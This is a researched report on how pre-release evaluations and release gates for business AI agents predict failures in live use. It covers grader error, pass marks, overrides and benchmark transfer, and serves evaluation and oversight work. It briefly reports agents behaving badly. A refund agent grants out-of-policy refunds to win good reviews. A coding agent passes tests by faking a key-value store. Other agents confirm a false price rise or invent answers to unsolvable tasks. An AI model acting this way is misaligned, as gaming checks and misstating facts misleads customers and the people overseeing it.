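# Production readiness evaluations for business AI: how well they predict failures in use

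## What a readiness evaluation is meant to predict, and how to score the prediction

A production readiness evaluation is a set of tests that a company runs on an AI system before release to decide whether the system is fit for live use. The system might answer customers, sort invoices or screen job applications, and it is often a new version of one already in service, for example with a different language model or rewritten instructions. The company tests the system on existing cases, but it wants to know how the system will behave over the coming months on cases nobody has seen yet. A pass is therefore a forecast, which the company can check against what happened once the system has been live for a while.

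For example, an online retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools or changing records. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. The retailer currently uses version A and wants to replace it with version B.

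### A forecast, a measurement and a limit on loss

Before the switch, the retailer runs version B on several hundred old refund requests. A grader, which may be a rule, a person or another language model, marks each output as acceptable or not. This is an offline evaluation, meaning a test on stored or simulated tasks that has no effect on real users. The retailer then uses the marks to decide whether version B may go live, a decision point called the release gate. The retailer has to choose the pass mark and the number of test cases.

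Once version B is live, the retailer keeps telemetry, which is a record of the system's inputs, steps, outputs, costs and results, used to detect faults. For the refund agent, this would include the sums it paid, the policy clauses it looked up and the complaints that followed. If the records look bad, the retailer can perform a rollback, which means returning to version A or switching the agent off and letting staff handle refunds. Mitchell's *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (2026) reports that Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company, suspended its agent. A typo in an email had led a customer to believe that a subscription would more than double in price, and the agent confirmed the increase. A test set drawn from older conversations would not have contained that email.

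Of the three controls, only the offline evaluation is used to predict failures. Telemetry measures what happens, and rollback limits the loss if the prediction was wrong. A weak prediction does less damage when the other two controls are quick. Suppose version B handles 1,000 requests a day and wrongly pays 2% of them. If the retailer notices after fifty days, it has made 1,000 bad payments; if it notices after an hour and withdraws the version at once, it has made about one. But rollback does not recover money already paid, and telemetry from version A is poor evidence about version B. A company needs all three controls if, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds, testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure mode. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in such tests and performance in the real world.

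The retailer also has to decide how much to let the agent do. Calibrated reliance means trusting a system with a task only as far as its measured reliability on that task supports. For example, the retailer might let the agent pay small refunds alone and send large ones to staff, and set the cutoff using evidence of how often the agent gets each kind right.

### From service reviews to the ML Test Score

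The term comes from software operations. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, do not take over a service until it has been through a production readiness review. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes how reviewers work through a checklist, checking, for example, whether an update hits too large a share of the system at once and whether failures that users can see set off an alert. The simplest form of the review usually dealt with a service that had already launched, and Google names that late start as the main limitation. Each service took two or three engineers and typically two or three quarters. A USENIX article lists observability, reliability, incident handling, scalability, security and disaster recovery as the usual areas of such reviews.

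That list doesn't cover whether the service gives the right answer. Programmers can test conventional software against a written specification of what it should do, but a system that learns its behaviour from data has no such specification. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea of a readiness checklist to machine learning with a rubric of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. The rubric includes all three controls. An automated check must "bless" or "veto" a model before it serves real traffic, monitoring must catch a fall in prediction quality, and operators must be able to return quickly to an earlier model and should practise doing so.

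A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. Its final score is the lowest of its totals for the four sections, so a team with seven points for model development and one for monitoring scores at most one. A score above five counts as exceptional. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them.

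The score counts good practices, which is different from predicting failures. Breck and colleagues checked their interpretation of the scores against several internal systems and people's qualitative impressions of them, which is much weaker evidence than a count of later failures. They also noted that validation data is always older than live data, so quality measured on it only estimates live quality. One of the 28 tests checks whether offline metrics correlate with live results.

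### Pass or fail against later failure

The most direct way to score a gate is to compare its verdicts with how the releases performed in use. Every agent makes some mistakes, so this comparison needs a rule for when a release has failed. The retailer might count a release as failed if more than 2% of its refund decisions in the first ninety days are wrong.

Suppose that 100 candidate releases reach the gate and that 20 of them would fail in use. The gate blocks 12 of those 20, along with 8 of the 80 that would not fail.

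| | Would fail in use | Would work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 12 | 8 (false blocks) | 20 |
| Gate passes | 8 (false passes) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A false pass is a version that passes the gate and then fails in use, and a false block is one that the gate stops although it would have worked. Of the 80 versions that pass, 8 fail in use, so the failure rate among releases falls from 20% to 10%. The tests account for this reduction, because blocking 20 versions at random would on average have stopped 4 bad ones and 16 good ones, leaving the rate at 20%.

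The share of correct verdicts is a less useful summary. This gate is right 84 times out of 100, compared with 80 for a company that has no gate and releases everything. The gate's value depends on the cost of each kind of error. It prevents 12 failures but holds back 8 good releases. Leaving aside the price of testing, it pays for itself if a failed release costs more than two-thirds of what a good one would have earned.

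### Direction of change

Often the retailer wants to know only whether version B will be better or worse than version A. The offline evaluation predicts which will be better, and a live experiment called an A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to the old or the new version, shows whether that prediction was right.

Both results are noisy, so comparing only their signs would count some chance agreements as correct predictions. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a study of a conversational assistant at Meta, compares intervals instead. The prediction is "up" if the whole offline interval lies above zero and "down" if it all lies below zero. If the interval straddles zero, there is no call. The live result is read the same way. A call is correct when both intervals lie on the same side of zero, and it is a wrong-direction call when they lie on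 opposite sides. If only the offline result is decisive, the call counts against precision, the share of decisive predictions that proved correct. If only the live result is decisive, the miss counts against recall, the share of decisive live changes that the offline result correctly predicted. The study measured user engagement, but the same scoring works equally well for refund errors or complaints.

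The retailer can end up with a bad release even when the tests correctly predict which version is better. Suppose the tests predict that version A will get 1% of refunds wrong and version B 0.5%, but the live rates are 4% and 3%. Version B is better, as predicted, but its live error rate is over the 2% limit, so it is a false pass.

### Predicted against realised failure rate

The forecast in that example is wrong about the failure rate, which is harder to predict. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) argues that most evaluations before release give limited evidence about how often a failure will occur. Developers choose many test cases because they are difficult, and a 10% failure rate on difficult cases does not imply any particular rate on ordinary ones.

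To score a rate forecast, Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, divide the larger of the predicted and realised rates by the smaller:

error factor = max(predicted ÷ realised, realised ÷ predicted)

Predicting a 2% failure rate when the actual rate is 3% is an error of a factor of 1.5, as is predicting 3% when the actual rate is 2%. In the example above, version B's rate was off by a factor of six. A test with no failures would make the ratio infinite, so the rate for K failures in N cases is calculated as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1) instead of K ÷ N. Zero failures in 500 requests then gives a rate of about 0.1%.

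The measure has two features that a business might not want. It treats underestimates and overestimates alike, though the retailer probably loses more from an underestimate. It also treats confusing 1 case in 100,000 with 2 the same as confusing 10% with 20%, because both errors are a factor of two, though the second would cost far more money.

Their method adds two safeguards that would suit any company. They use the same fixed grader before and after release, because a change of grader could look like a change in the agent. They also compare the forecast with a naive one, which assumes that each kind of failure will stay as common as it was in the previous version. If an elaborate evaluation is no more accurate than the naive forecast, it has added little, even if its error is small.

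OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, treats closeness of rates as the most demanding standard, above direction. Both accounts also score coverage, which is whether an important kind of failure missing from the list turned up after release. Coverage matters because evaluators can't forecast the rate of a failure they haven't thought to count.

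### The outcomes that nobody sees

Almost no company could complete the table of 100 releases, because the 20 blocked versions never go live. The retailer knows that it released 80 versions and that 8 of them failed, but it does not know that the 20 blocked ones divide into 12 and 8.

The retailer's records can't show whether the gate works, because they would be the same however many of the 20 blocked versions would have failed. If 2 would have failed, 10 of the original 100 were bad, so the failure rate without the gate would also have been 10% and the tests achieved nothing. If none would have failed, releasing everything would have given a rate of 8%, so the gate made things slightly worse. If all 20 would have failed, the gate cut the rate from 28% to 10% and never stopped a good release.

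Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released the defendant. Similarly, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a bank sees whether an applicant defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant took it. In the notation of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker computes a score f(X) from what it can observe, accepts the case if f(X) ≥ τ, and sees the outcome Y only for accepted cases. A release gate fits this description, with X as a version's test record and τ as the pass mark.

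*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research on lending which found that studying only the accepted cases, and assuming the rest are similar, misrepresents how accurate an algorithm is across all applicants. Adjusting for test scores may not correct this, because the people who decide may act on things that the data does not record. For example, a release manager might block version B because the team looked rushed, which the scores would not show. Research on live experiments has the same problem. Li and colleagues state that their results cover only completed experiments and do not test how well the method would screen the full set of candidates.

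A company can recover some of the missing outcomes, at a price:

- It can follow up the versions that failed the gate and went live anyway because someone overrode the result. These are unlikely to be typical, since somebody had a reason to believe in them.
- It can compare release managers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies data in which different people decide different cases, and where one manager is more lenient than another, some versions go live that the stricter one would have stopped.
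- It can release something worse on purpose. Breck and colleagues suggest a small live experiment with a deliberately degraded model, to see whether a lower offline score really does bring worse live results.
- It can run a blocked version on live requests and throw the answers away, an arrangement that Google calls a dark launch. For the refund agent this would show what the version would have paid, though not how customers would have reacted.

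Software also differs from most loans in that developers usually repair a blocked version and submit it again. The version that eventually goes live is therefore a different one, and its success does not show that the block was a mistake.

### What counts as a failure

So far, failure has meant only a wrong refund decision. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company SAP, lists many other things an evaluation can measure, including output quality, delay, cost, consistency over repeated runs and compliance with policy. The refund agent might pay the right sum but skip an identity check the policy requires. It might decide correctly but make so many calls to a language model that a clerk would have been cheaper. Or it might be right to refuse a refund but do so in a way that leaves a distressed customer worse off.

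A system can also do better on one measure by doing worse on another. Future Humanism, a website, describes a case it attributes to IBM, in which a customer talked a service agent into an improper refund and then left a good review. The agent then granted more refunds outside policy to earn more good reviews, so it did well on customer satisfaction while breaking the refund policy. The story is second-hand (Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits it to Barbara Booth at CNBC), so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

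The choice can change how well a gate appears to perform. In the earlier example, 8 of the 80 releases that passed went on to fail, a rate of 10%. If the retailer also counts policy breaches, and 12 of the 72 "good" releases had too many, the rate rises to 20 in 80, or 25%, although neither the tests nor the agents have changed. Some of the false blocks may also turn out to have been correct.

The score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent handles a given request correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts but a 66% chance of succeeding all four times. Mohammadi and colleagues consider success on every attempt the better measure for critical work, and a retailer that has to treat similar customers the same way would presumably prefer it too.

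Averages can also hide failures. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes systems whose overall metrics stay acceptable while their decisions are consistently wrong for one group of users. One team that Breck and colleagues interviewed realised during the interview that it could not tell if its global service was performing badly in a single country. For the retailer, a 2% overall error rate could include a 30% error rate among customers who write in Portuguese. Whether that release counts as a failure depends on whether someone decided beforehand to measure errors for those customers separately.

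## How a binding evaluation decides a release

A binding evaluation blocks the release of a system that fails it, unless a named person overrides the result on record. Without that rule, a manager with a launch date to meet can ignore a bad result. The retailer with the refund agent would choose its test cases, freeze the exact version under test, run it several times on each case, grade the outputs and compare the score with a pass mark set beforehand. Version B would go live only if it met the pass mark or someone with the authority to override the result signed for its release.

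*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a binding evaluation for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. Every new build must meet five limits.

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Test cases completed without a fault | at least 80% |
| Follow-up questions answered with the earlier conversation intact | at least 90% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | under 15 seconds |
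| Safety and attack tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers that cite a source where they need one | at least 80% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five targets, rejects one that falls below 70% of any target, and holds the rest for engineers to review. Over four weeks it ran 38 times and rejected two builds. Both had completed every test case without a fault, but they cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one, below the 56% rejection line for that measure. A gate that measured only task success and speed would have promoted both. Because the assistant was still in internal testing, nobody can tell how many of the 36 promoted builds would have been false passes with real customers.

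### Test cases and the version under test

Suppose the retailer draws 300 past refund requests at random and version B gets all of them right. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

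When every test is clean, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the retailer's agent handles 50,000 requests a month, 300 clean tests are still consistent with up to about 500 wrong decisions a month. Lowering that bound to 50 would take about 3,000 clean tests.

The bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of live cases. Test sets built in other ways can still reveal faults, but they don't support this kind of calculation. The cases must also be independent, since fifty requests about the same delayed shipment are closer to one test than to fifty.

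Maiorano's test set mixed questions from internal use with invented traps, attacks and past failures, so it was not a random sample. It grew from 59 cases to 133 during the study, and the pass rate drifted down as the cases got harder. The retailer would do better with a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a separate set to test for the mistakes it most wants to avoid.

Some test cases will be wrong. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) examined 40 failed runs on *τ-bench*, their benchmark of simulated customer service, and traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. With a 2% failure limit and 300 cases, seven wrong answer keys would block a perfect agent.

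The version under test includes everything that can change the agent's behaviour: the language model, the written instructions, the tools and the policy documents it searches. If any of these changes after the test, even to a better language model, the result applies only to the old version. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports developers' accounts that a newer model can break an agent built around an older one, and some teams keep the old model running for that reason. Retesting after every change can be quick. Maiorano's gate ran whenever developers merged new code, and each extra test added about six seconds, so 300 tests would take roughly half an hour.

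### Repeated trials

A language model can handle the same request differently each time, so a single run per case leaves the retailer guessing whether a success was luck. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

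C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, this gives 28 ÷ 45, or 62%.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) quotes a result from that work as 60% success on single runs and 25% consistency over "multiple trials", without giving the number of trials. The original figures are for GPT-4o on retail tasks in 2024. It succeeded on 61.2% of single runs, but it succeeded in all eight of eight runs on fewer than 25% of tasks.

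If every attempt had the same independent 61.2% chance of success, the figure for eight attempts would be 0.612^8, or about 2%. The agent did far better because its failures clustered on particular tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest would match both the 61.2% success rate and the actual figure for eight attempts. The clustering was only partial, because if each task had either always succeeded or always failed, the figure for eight attempts would have stayed at 61%. When Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o did worse on tasks that required more changes to the database.

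If version B fails mostly on requests that involve several items, the retailer can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest, but no such rule will help if the failures are random across all requests. When failures cluster by request, repeated runs also can't replace testing more requests. Five clean runs on each of 60 requests make 300 runs, but if each request either always works or always fails, they provide only as much information as 60 runs, one per request, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

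Newer models are better at the tasks but still erratic. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Consistency remained low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that companies require a minimum consistency before an agent moves from a pilot to production.

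### Reworded requests and failing tools

Repeating a test exactly leaves out two common problems: customers phrase the same request differently, and the software an agent relies on sometimes fails. Gupta built ReliabilityBench to measure the effects of both. It has 20 invented tasks, five each in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. A program checks whether the agent left the records in the right state, so the benchmark doesn't need a human or language-model grader. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. One design alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other also reflects on its failures before trying again.

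The light rewording swapped in synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the request. The heavier one also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details and included corrections partway through. With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on the heavier rewording. If there were 160 runs at each level, as the design implies, failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o ended with about the same success rate, 88.8%, and cost 82 times as much to run.

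For tool faults, Gupta made a share of the agent's calls fail and ran 80 trials for each type of fault:

| Injected fault | Success rate | Failures in 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Incomplete responses only | 97.5% | 2 |
| Mixture of faults | 96.25% | 3 |
| Refusals because of too many requests | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that rate-limit refusals do the most damage, but they differ from the mixture by two runs, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between agent designs is slightly stronger. The simpler design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52.

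Gupta also advises companies to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the experiments don't support that. The success rate with rewording and faults combined was 84%, about 13 percentage points below the baseline, and none of the runs took place in production. The study also ran each configuration only twice, so it didn't test consistency much.

Rabanser and colleagues provide broader evidence on the same two conditions. They wrote five paraphrases of each task and gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, though a retry could succeed. Most models coped well with the faults, but sensitivity to wording varied a lot between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. For the refund agent, the easiest useful addition to the test set is therefore probably the same request worded in several ways that customers would write it, including with typos.

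### Errors by the grader

With several hundred cases, several runs of each and a new test after every change, the retailer will be tempted to use a language model as the grader. That grader will miss some wrong refund decisions and object to some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it accepts. The failure rate it reports mixes real failures with false alarms:

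observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, an observed failure rate of 5% implies a true rate of 0.03 ÷ 0.78, or about 3.8%. In 1,000 decisions, about 38 are wrong, and the grader flags 31 of them. It also flags 19 of the 962 correct ones, so 19 of its 50 flags, or nearly two in five, are false alarms.

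When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If the grader's specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the same measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 2.6%, and at 99% it would mean 5.1%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct decisions that people have checked by hand. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good decisions would put a perfect agent right at the retailer's 2% limit.

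*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for the corrected rate that allow for error in both the hand-checked sample and the test. (It counts correct answers instead of failures, so sensitivity and specificity trade places in its formulas.) In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals built on the uncorrected score almost never did. The hand-checked sample can contain a different share of failures from the test, so the retailer can deliberately fill it with bad decisions, which are otherwise scarce. But the grader's error rates must be the same in both. If version B makes subtler mistakes than version A did, a sensitivity measured on version A will be too high for version B. The correction also requires a grader that can tell good decisions from bad. If sensitivity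 and specificity add up to exactly 1, the grader flags both equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the sum is only slightly above 1, because the denominator is then small.

If people have to check several hundred decisions anyway, the retailer could use their marks directly, without the automatic grader. Lee and colleagues compared these options for an equal number of human labels. They tested seven language-model graders against votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough to give a tighter estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a smaller model was accurate enough. The grader in the example above also falls slightly short by their formula. The retailer can still use it to rank versions or pick out cases for staff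 to read, but the human marks alone would give a better estimate of the failure rate.

Users' votes on chat answers are also a poor guide to how well a grader would agree with someone who knows the refund policy, so the retailer needs labels from its own experienced staff. The grader also needs to see more than the agent's final message. Maiorano compared a language-model grader with the release gate on 60 cases and found a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from slow answers and requests sent to the wrong component, neither of which shows in the text of a reply. The grader noticed poor content that the gate's other checks had missed. Yao and colleagues avoided a language-model grader by comparing the final database with the correct one. This check is fast and consistent, but they acknowledge that it would pass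 an agent that processed the right return without asking the customer to confirm.

### Where to set the pass mark

Even with perfect grading, the result of a 300-case test depends heavily on chance. The retailer wants to release only versions with a failure rate below 2%. It could pass any version that makes up to six wrong decisions, which is 2% of 300. Or it could require the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 2%, which allows at most one wrong decision.

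| Pass mark for 300 cases | Chance that a version with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that a version with a 3% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six wrong | 97% | 20% |
| Up to one wrong | 20% | 0.1% |

The lenient pass mark lets through one in five versions that are well over the limit, while the strict mark blocks four in five that are well under it. Choosing between them is easier with more test cases. With 3,000 cases, the strict mark would pass the 1% version almost every time.

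*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. Its gate deploys a version that clearly passes, blocks one that clearly fails, and sends inconclusive results to a person, along with any result from tests that covered too little of the system. If the retailer required 95% confidence to pass or fail a version, two to ten wrong decisions in 300 would be inconclusive, and a version with a true error rate of 1% would get that verdict about 80% of the time. With a test this small, human reviewers would make most of the release decisions.

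The company should base the pass mark on the losses it can bear. Maiorano instead set the mark for task success at 80% because earlier builds had scored 92–95% and the developers wanted room to experiment. The lowest score in 38 runs was 91.5%, so no run came close to failing. Severe failures need a separate limit. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average. In their customer service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The retailer might therefore block any version that refunds the wrong person even once, whatever its average score.

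### Overrides and ways around the gate

The gate is binding only if the retailer writes down the test cases, the number of runs, the grader and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The release software should then block any version that hasn't passed, unless a named person deliberately overrides the block.

The simplest way for a team to weaken the gate is to change the pass mark after seeing the score. Suppose version B gets eight decisions wrong when the limit is six, and the team argues that nine would have been reasonable from the start. For a version with a true failure rate of 3%, raising the limit from six to nine increases the chance of passing from 20% to 59%. Resubmitting the same version has a similar effect. With a limit of six and new cases each time, a version with the same failure rate has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A rule that counts every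 attempt and allows a new one only after a real change prevents this.

Dropping a test is harder to judge. Maiorano merged two measures, task success and helpfulness, after they had ranked all 38 runs identically, and the gate lost no information. The measure for citing sources caused both rejections, yet it stayed at 100% from the third run to the thirty-third. A team looking for tests to cut during those weeks might well have chosen it. A test that never fails may be redundant, or it may cover a fault that hasn't come back yet, and the team should have to explain which it believes before removing the test.

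Some overrides are sensible. A version that fails on speed but fixes a dangerous fault in the current one should probably go live. The record should name the person who made the override, the failed measure, the score and the reason. It can also include a condition, such as a lower limit on the refunds the agent may pay without human approval. If the reason isn't recorded, the retailer will learn much less when it later follows up an overridden release.

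### How companies evaluate deployed agents

Many companies with agents in use have no gate like this. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams in 2025 and found that 15 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring, so most of their evidence came after people had started using the system.

Only 31 survey respondents answered the optional question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Human checking was the most common method, at 74%, followed by language-model graders at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. The 74% includes human approval of an agent's work in daily use as well as human grading before release, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of these systems had passed a human-graded test. Every interviewed team that used a language-model grader also used human review. Some teams sent outputs with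 low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

Pan and colleagues drew participants largely from their professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews help explain why test sets are rare. One team builds voice agents for clients with different tools and local phrasing, so a standard test would not fit any of them. An insurance team finds out whether its agent was right only when a payment falls through or a patient's approval is late. Many teams compensate by keeping people involved. Of 60 deployed systems in the survey, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

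Of the five teams that had a test set, one wrote it from scratch with experts' answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in quite different businesses had settled on the same routine. They started with a small set of questions and agreed answers, added real interactions as they came in, and had experts review the additions. In regulated fields, where little public data is available, collecting and labelling the cases took months.

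## Why offline benchmark scores transfer poorly to business tasks

A company without its own test set can look up a language model's scores on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The scores are free and cover more models than the company could test itself. But a score only measures how a model did on the benchmark's tasks under the benchmark's conditions, and the company's own tasks and conditions may differ.

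### Tasks unlike the company's own

A benchmark score carries over to other work only if the models that do well on the benchmark also do well on that work. Roig (2025) checked this for routine office work in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*. In Roig's benchmark, the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), agents create files, extract lines from long documents, analyse tables and query databases. A program fills each of the 19 question templates 30 times with random names and data, which produces 570 questions. Most of the 35 model configurations in the study answered the full set eight times. The configurations were mostly older open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

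Standard benchmark rankings predicted KAMI results poorly. Llama 3.1 70B came second from last among 18 models on τ²-bench Telecom, a customer support benchmark that succeeded τ-bench, but it scored 73.4% on KAMI, the third-best result in the same group. Roig's figures for the 18 models give a rank correlation of about 0.06 between the two tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

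Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which hopes to make KAMI an industry standard and so gains if existing benchmarks look poor. KAMI's tasks are artificial too, and Roig compares benchmarks with one another, not with results in live use. The disagreement shows that the two tests measure different abilities, but not which would better predict an agent's performance at a real company. Roig also writes that no original Qwen3 model beat the older Qwen2.5 72B, but in the reported figures a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 72.7% with its reasoning mode on, against 71.1% for the older model.

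Roig's follow-up, *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), is more useful for designing tests. Roig read 900 records of KAMI runs by three models, the best of which, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 92.2% on the full benchmark. Four kinds of failure recurred: models acted before checking, for example by guessing a database's layout; replaced missing items with similar ones; made errors when given irrelevant data; and failed under heavier workloads. A refund agent that replaced a missing order with a similar one would refund the wrong purchase, and a benchmark in which every order exists would not reveal this failure.

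Company data is also messier than most test data. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes the Data Agent Benchmark, which tries to reproduce this messiness. Each task spreads its data over at least two database systems whose records don't match neatly, and some of the values that link them are embedded in free text. The retailer would have the same problem if it kept orders in one system and payments in another, and staff typed the order number into a notes field.

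### Requirements nobody wrote down

Even a test built for one job can fail to check whether the result serves its purpose. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

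Krentsel and colleagues explain this with two gaps. A developer or agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the written requirements, and M, the environment model, is a set of assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. The requirement gap is the difference between R and what people want, and the model gap is the difference between M and the real world. The database example has a requirement gap because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. It also has a model gap because the test used predictable values, while real users would store arbitrary ones.

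Lorica (2026) also points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but the agent could still have delivered a store that loses its data in a crash if nobody had written down the requirement that data survive one.

A requirement can be missing, ambiguous, out of date or in conflict with another requirement. Some people discover a requirement only after seeing a result they didn't want. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent pays its first four-figure refund. Adding reviewers may not help if they all work from the same incomplete documents. Even a formal proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are right. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that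 no company can certify either gap as closed in a changing world. Their framework explains individual failures well, but it doesn't measure how often each gap causes failures.

A related mistake is to test a convenient part of a system instead of what the user does with it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of the failed runs in its tests, the coding agent had either skipped a relevant check of the user's path or tested a substitute for it. For example, an internal routine could pass its test while the live service went on using the old code. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents skip the same check and succeed anyway. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing whether the agent calculates the right refund without checking that the money reaches the customer.

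### AlphaEval and tasks from real companies

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, tried to build a benchmark that includes the unwritten requirements of business tasks. They spent about a month working with each of seven companies, through weekly meetings and site visits. One company first described its need as converting Word documents into structured data. In the meetings, they learned that the job also involved working out the phases of a clinical trial, the rules that trigger each form and the limits on what each field may contain.

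The researchers and each company then chose a part of the work that could stand alone as a test. The company's experts supplied or checked the reference answers, using real business decisions where they could. In one task, the agent has to pick six of 24 applicants for an internship, and a program compares its choices with the company's actual interview list. The researchers kept the companies' loose wording. They tried each task on leading agents and revised it with the company, usually three or four times. They ended up with 94 tasks in six fields.

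The best of 14 tested combinations of six language models and four agent products was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which averaged 64.41 out of 100. Many tasks give partial credit, so this doesn't mean it completed 64% of them. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so the score is better read as a result from early 2026 than as a limit.

| Field | Number of tasks | Average of 14 combinations | Best score |
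|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 61.7 | 88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | 30.0 | 38.9 |

Many of the failures would be expensive in a business. In clinical trial tasks, one wrong starting date made every later visit date wrong. Investment reports gave a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. When a procurement problem had no valid solution, most answers contained a made-up one instead of a statement that none existed. Other answers contained sensible analysis in a format that the company couldn't use in its next step.

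AlphaEval's tasks come from live businesses, but its main results don't compare the agents' scores with how the same agents performed in those businesses. The agents worked in an isolated test environment. Lu and colleagues found that the language-model grader broadly agreed with two human experts, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.78. However, the grader was Claude Opus 4.6 and may have favoured the winning entry, which used the same model. The closest measure to a live outcome is agreement with recruiters' real interview decisions, which doesn't show whether the chosen candidates were any good.

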